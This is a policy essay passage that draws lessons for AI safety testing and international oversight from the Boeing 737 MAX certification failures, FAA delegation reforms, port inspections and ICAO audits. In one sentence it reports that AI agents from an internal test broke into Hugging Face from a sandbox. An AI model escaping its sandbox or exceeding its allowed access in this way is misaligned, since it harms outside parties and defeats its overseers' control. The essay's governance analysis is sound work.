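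In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle several FAA enforcement cases and faced up to $24 million more in penalties if it broke the agreement. The committee cites a Washington Post report that Boeing had missed some of its obligations by 2019, and that the FAA had not used its power to collect the additional money.

The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General reported in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established approval process, but the process was poor at handling new technology in an old design. Regulators treated the MAX as a version of a plane first approved in 1967, so they mainly examined what had changed and did not hold it to every modern requirement. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS novel, partly because a military tanker already had a version of it.

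The EU's code of practice similarly exempts an AI model from independent evaluation if it resembles one already shown to be safe. A model with the same architecture as its predecessor may behave differently once its developer gives it new tools or more time to work, so someone other than the developer should judge how similar the two models are.

### The reform and the end of automatic trust

The US Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. It requires manufacturers to disclose critical safety information, gives the FAA a say over which of their employees may act on its behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with those employees. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical system.

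Doubts about the FAA's independence persisted during the plane's return to service. That same month, staff of the Senate Commerce Committee alleged that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. That October, nearly four years after the reform, DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the FAA's processes for dealing with production problems were ineffective.

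The FAA has since tried a more careful form of delegation. It had stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for new MAX planes in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022. From September 2025, the two issued them in alternate weeks. FAA (2026) reports that they found comparable production quality over eight months, so the FAA let Boeing issue all of the certificates again from 20 July 2026. The comparison is good evidence about routine checks on finished planes, but weaker evidence about whether Boeing's employees would report a flaw in a new design.

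Other countries defer to the American regulator less readily than they did. After the second crash, China, the EU, Canada and others grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* calls the international review a blow to the agency's long-established primacy. The European regulator did its own review and let the plane fly again in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA, with some conditions of its own. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

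### What AI can borrow

Ports and airports enforce common rules without a world government because owners lose money if their ships cannot dock or their planes cannot land. The European Union already has similar leverage over AI developers that sell there, and mid-sized countries could gain some by requiring safety tests for market access. They would probably have to act together. Shipowners could not easily avoid fourteen European countries at once, but Meta withheld some models even from the whole EU market.

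An AI model, however, does not have to stop anywhere for inspection. A developer can serve foreign customers over the internet, and anyone can download an open-weight model in minutes. A model that a company uses only in its own laboratory never enters a foreign market, but it can still do damage abroad. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from an internal test, so no rule about market access would have given a foreign inspector the chance to examine the sandbox. Data centres are the closest equivalent to ports, but the leading developers can keep most of theirs in their own countries.

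Port inspectors in 1982 could also check ships against standards that governments had already agreed on, and an inspector can see whether a fire door closes. Governments would need to agree on tests and limits for AI models before they could inspect them in the same way. They could then adopt the amendment procedure that ICAO and SOLAS use, under which a technical change takes effect unless enough members object. This procedure would suit AI thresholds, which need frequent updates.

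The white and black lists would be harder to copy for AI because there are so few frontier models. If a country's regulator let through a dangerous model 7% of the time, it would still have about a 70% chance of a clean record after five models, and an 11% chance after 30.

ICAO's audits of governments may be a more promising example for agreements between rivals to follow. Auditors could check whether a country has a law on frontier models, a regulator with the power to stop a release, and enough qualified staff, without seeing a model's weights or training data. These audits would reveal far less than the data centre inspections that a limit on training would require. But the United States would fail because it has no such regulator, and China could pass on paper while exempting its military, much as the Chicago Convention exempts military aircraft.

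The MAX is a warning for plans that hand AI testing to private bodies. The American AI institute could not afford enough staff to supervise several frontier developers, so it would be in much the same position as the FAA's 24 engineers. Amodei's embedded evaluators would at least be independent of the developer, unlike Boeing's representatives. They would also need a duty to tell the regulator what they learn, because the Boeing employees who knew about the 10-second test broke no rule by not reporting it.

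A public institute could adapt the alternate-weeks trial by repeating some of a private auditor's tests and comparing the results. If the institute found a way round a model's safeguards that the auditor had missed, it could withdraw the auditor's approval, as the FAA did with Boeing's. The institute would need to be able to find such flaws without the auditor's help, so the government would still need its own experts, even though delegation saves it some work.
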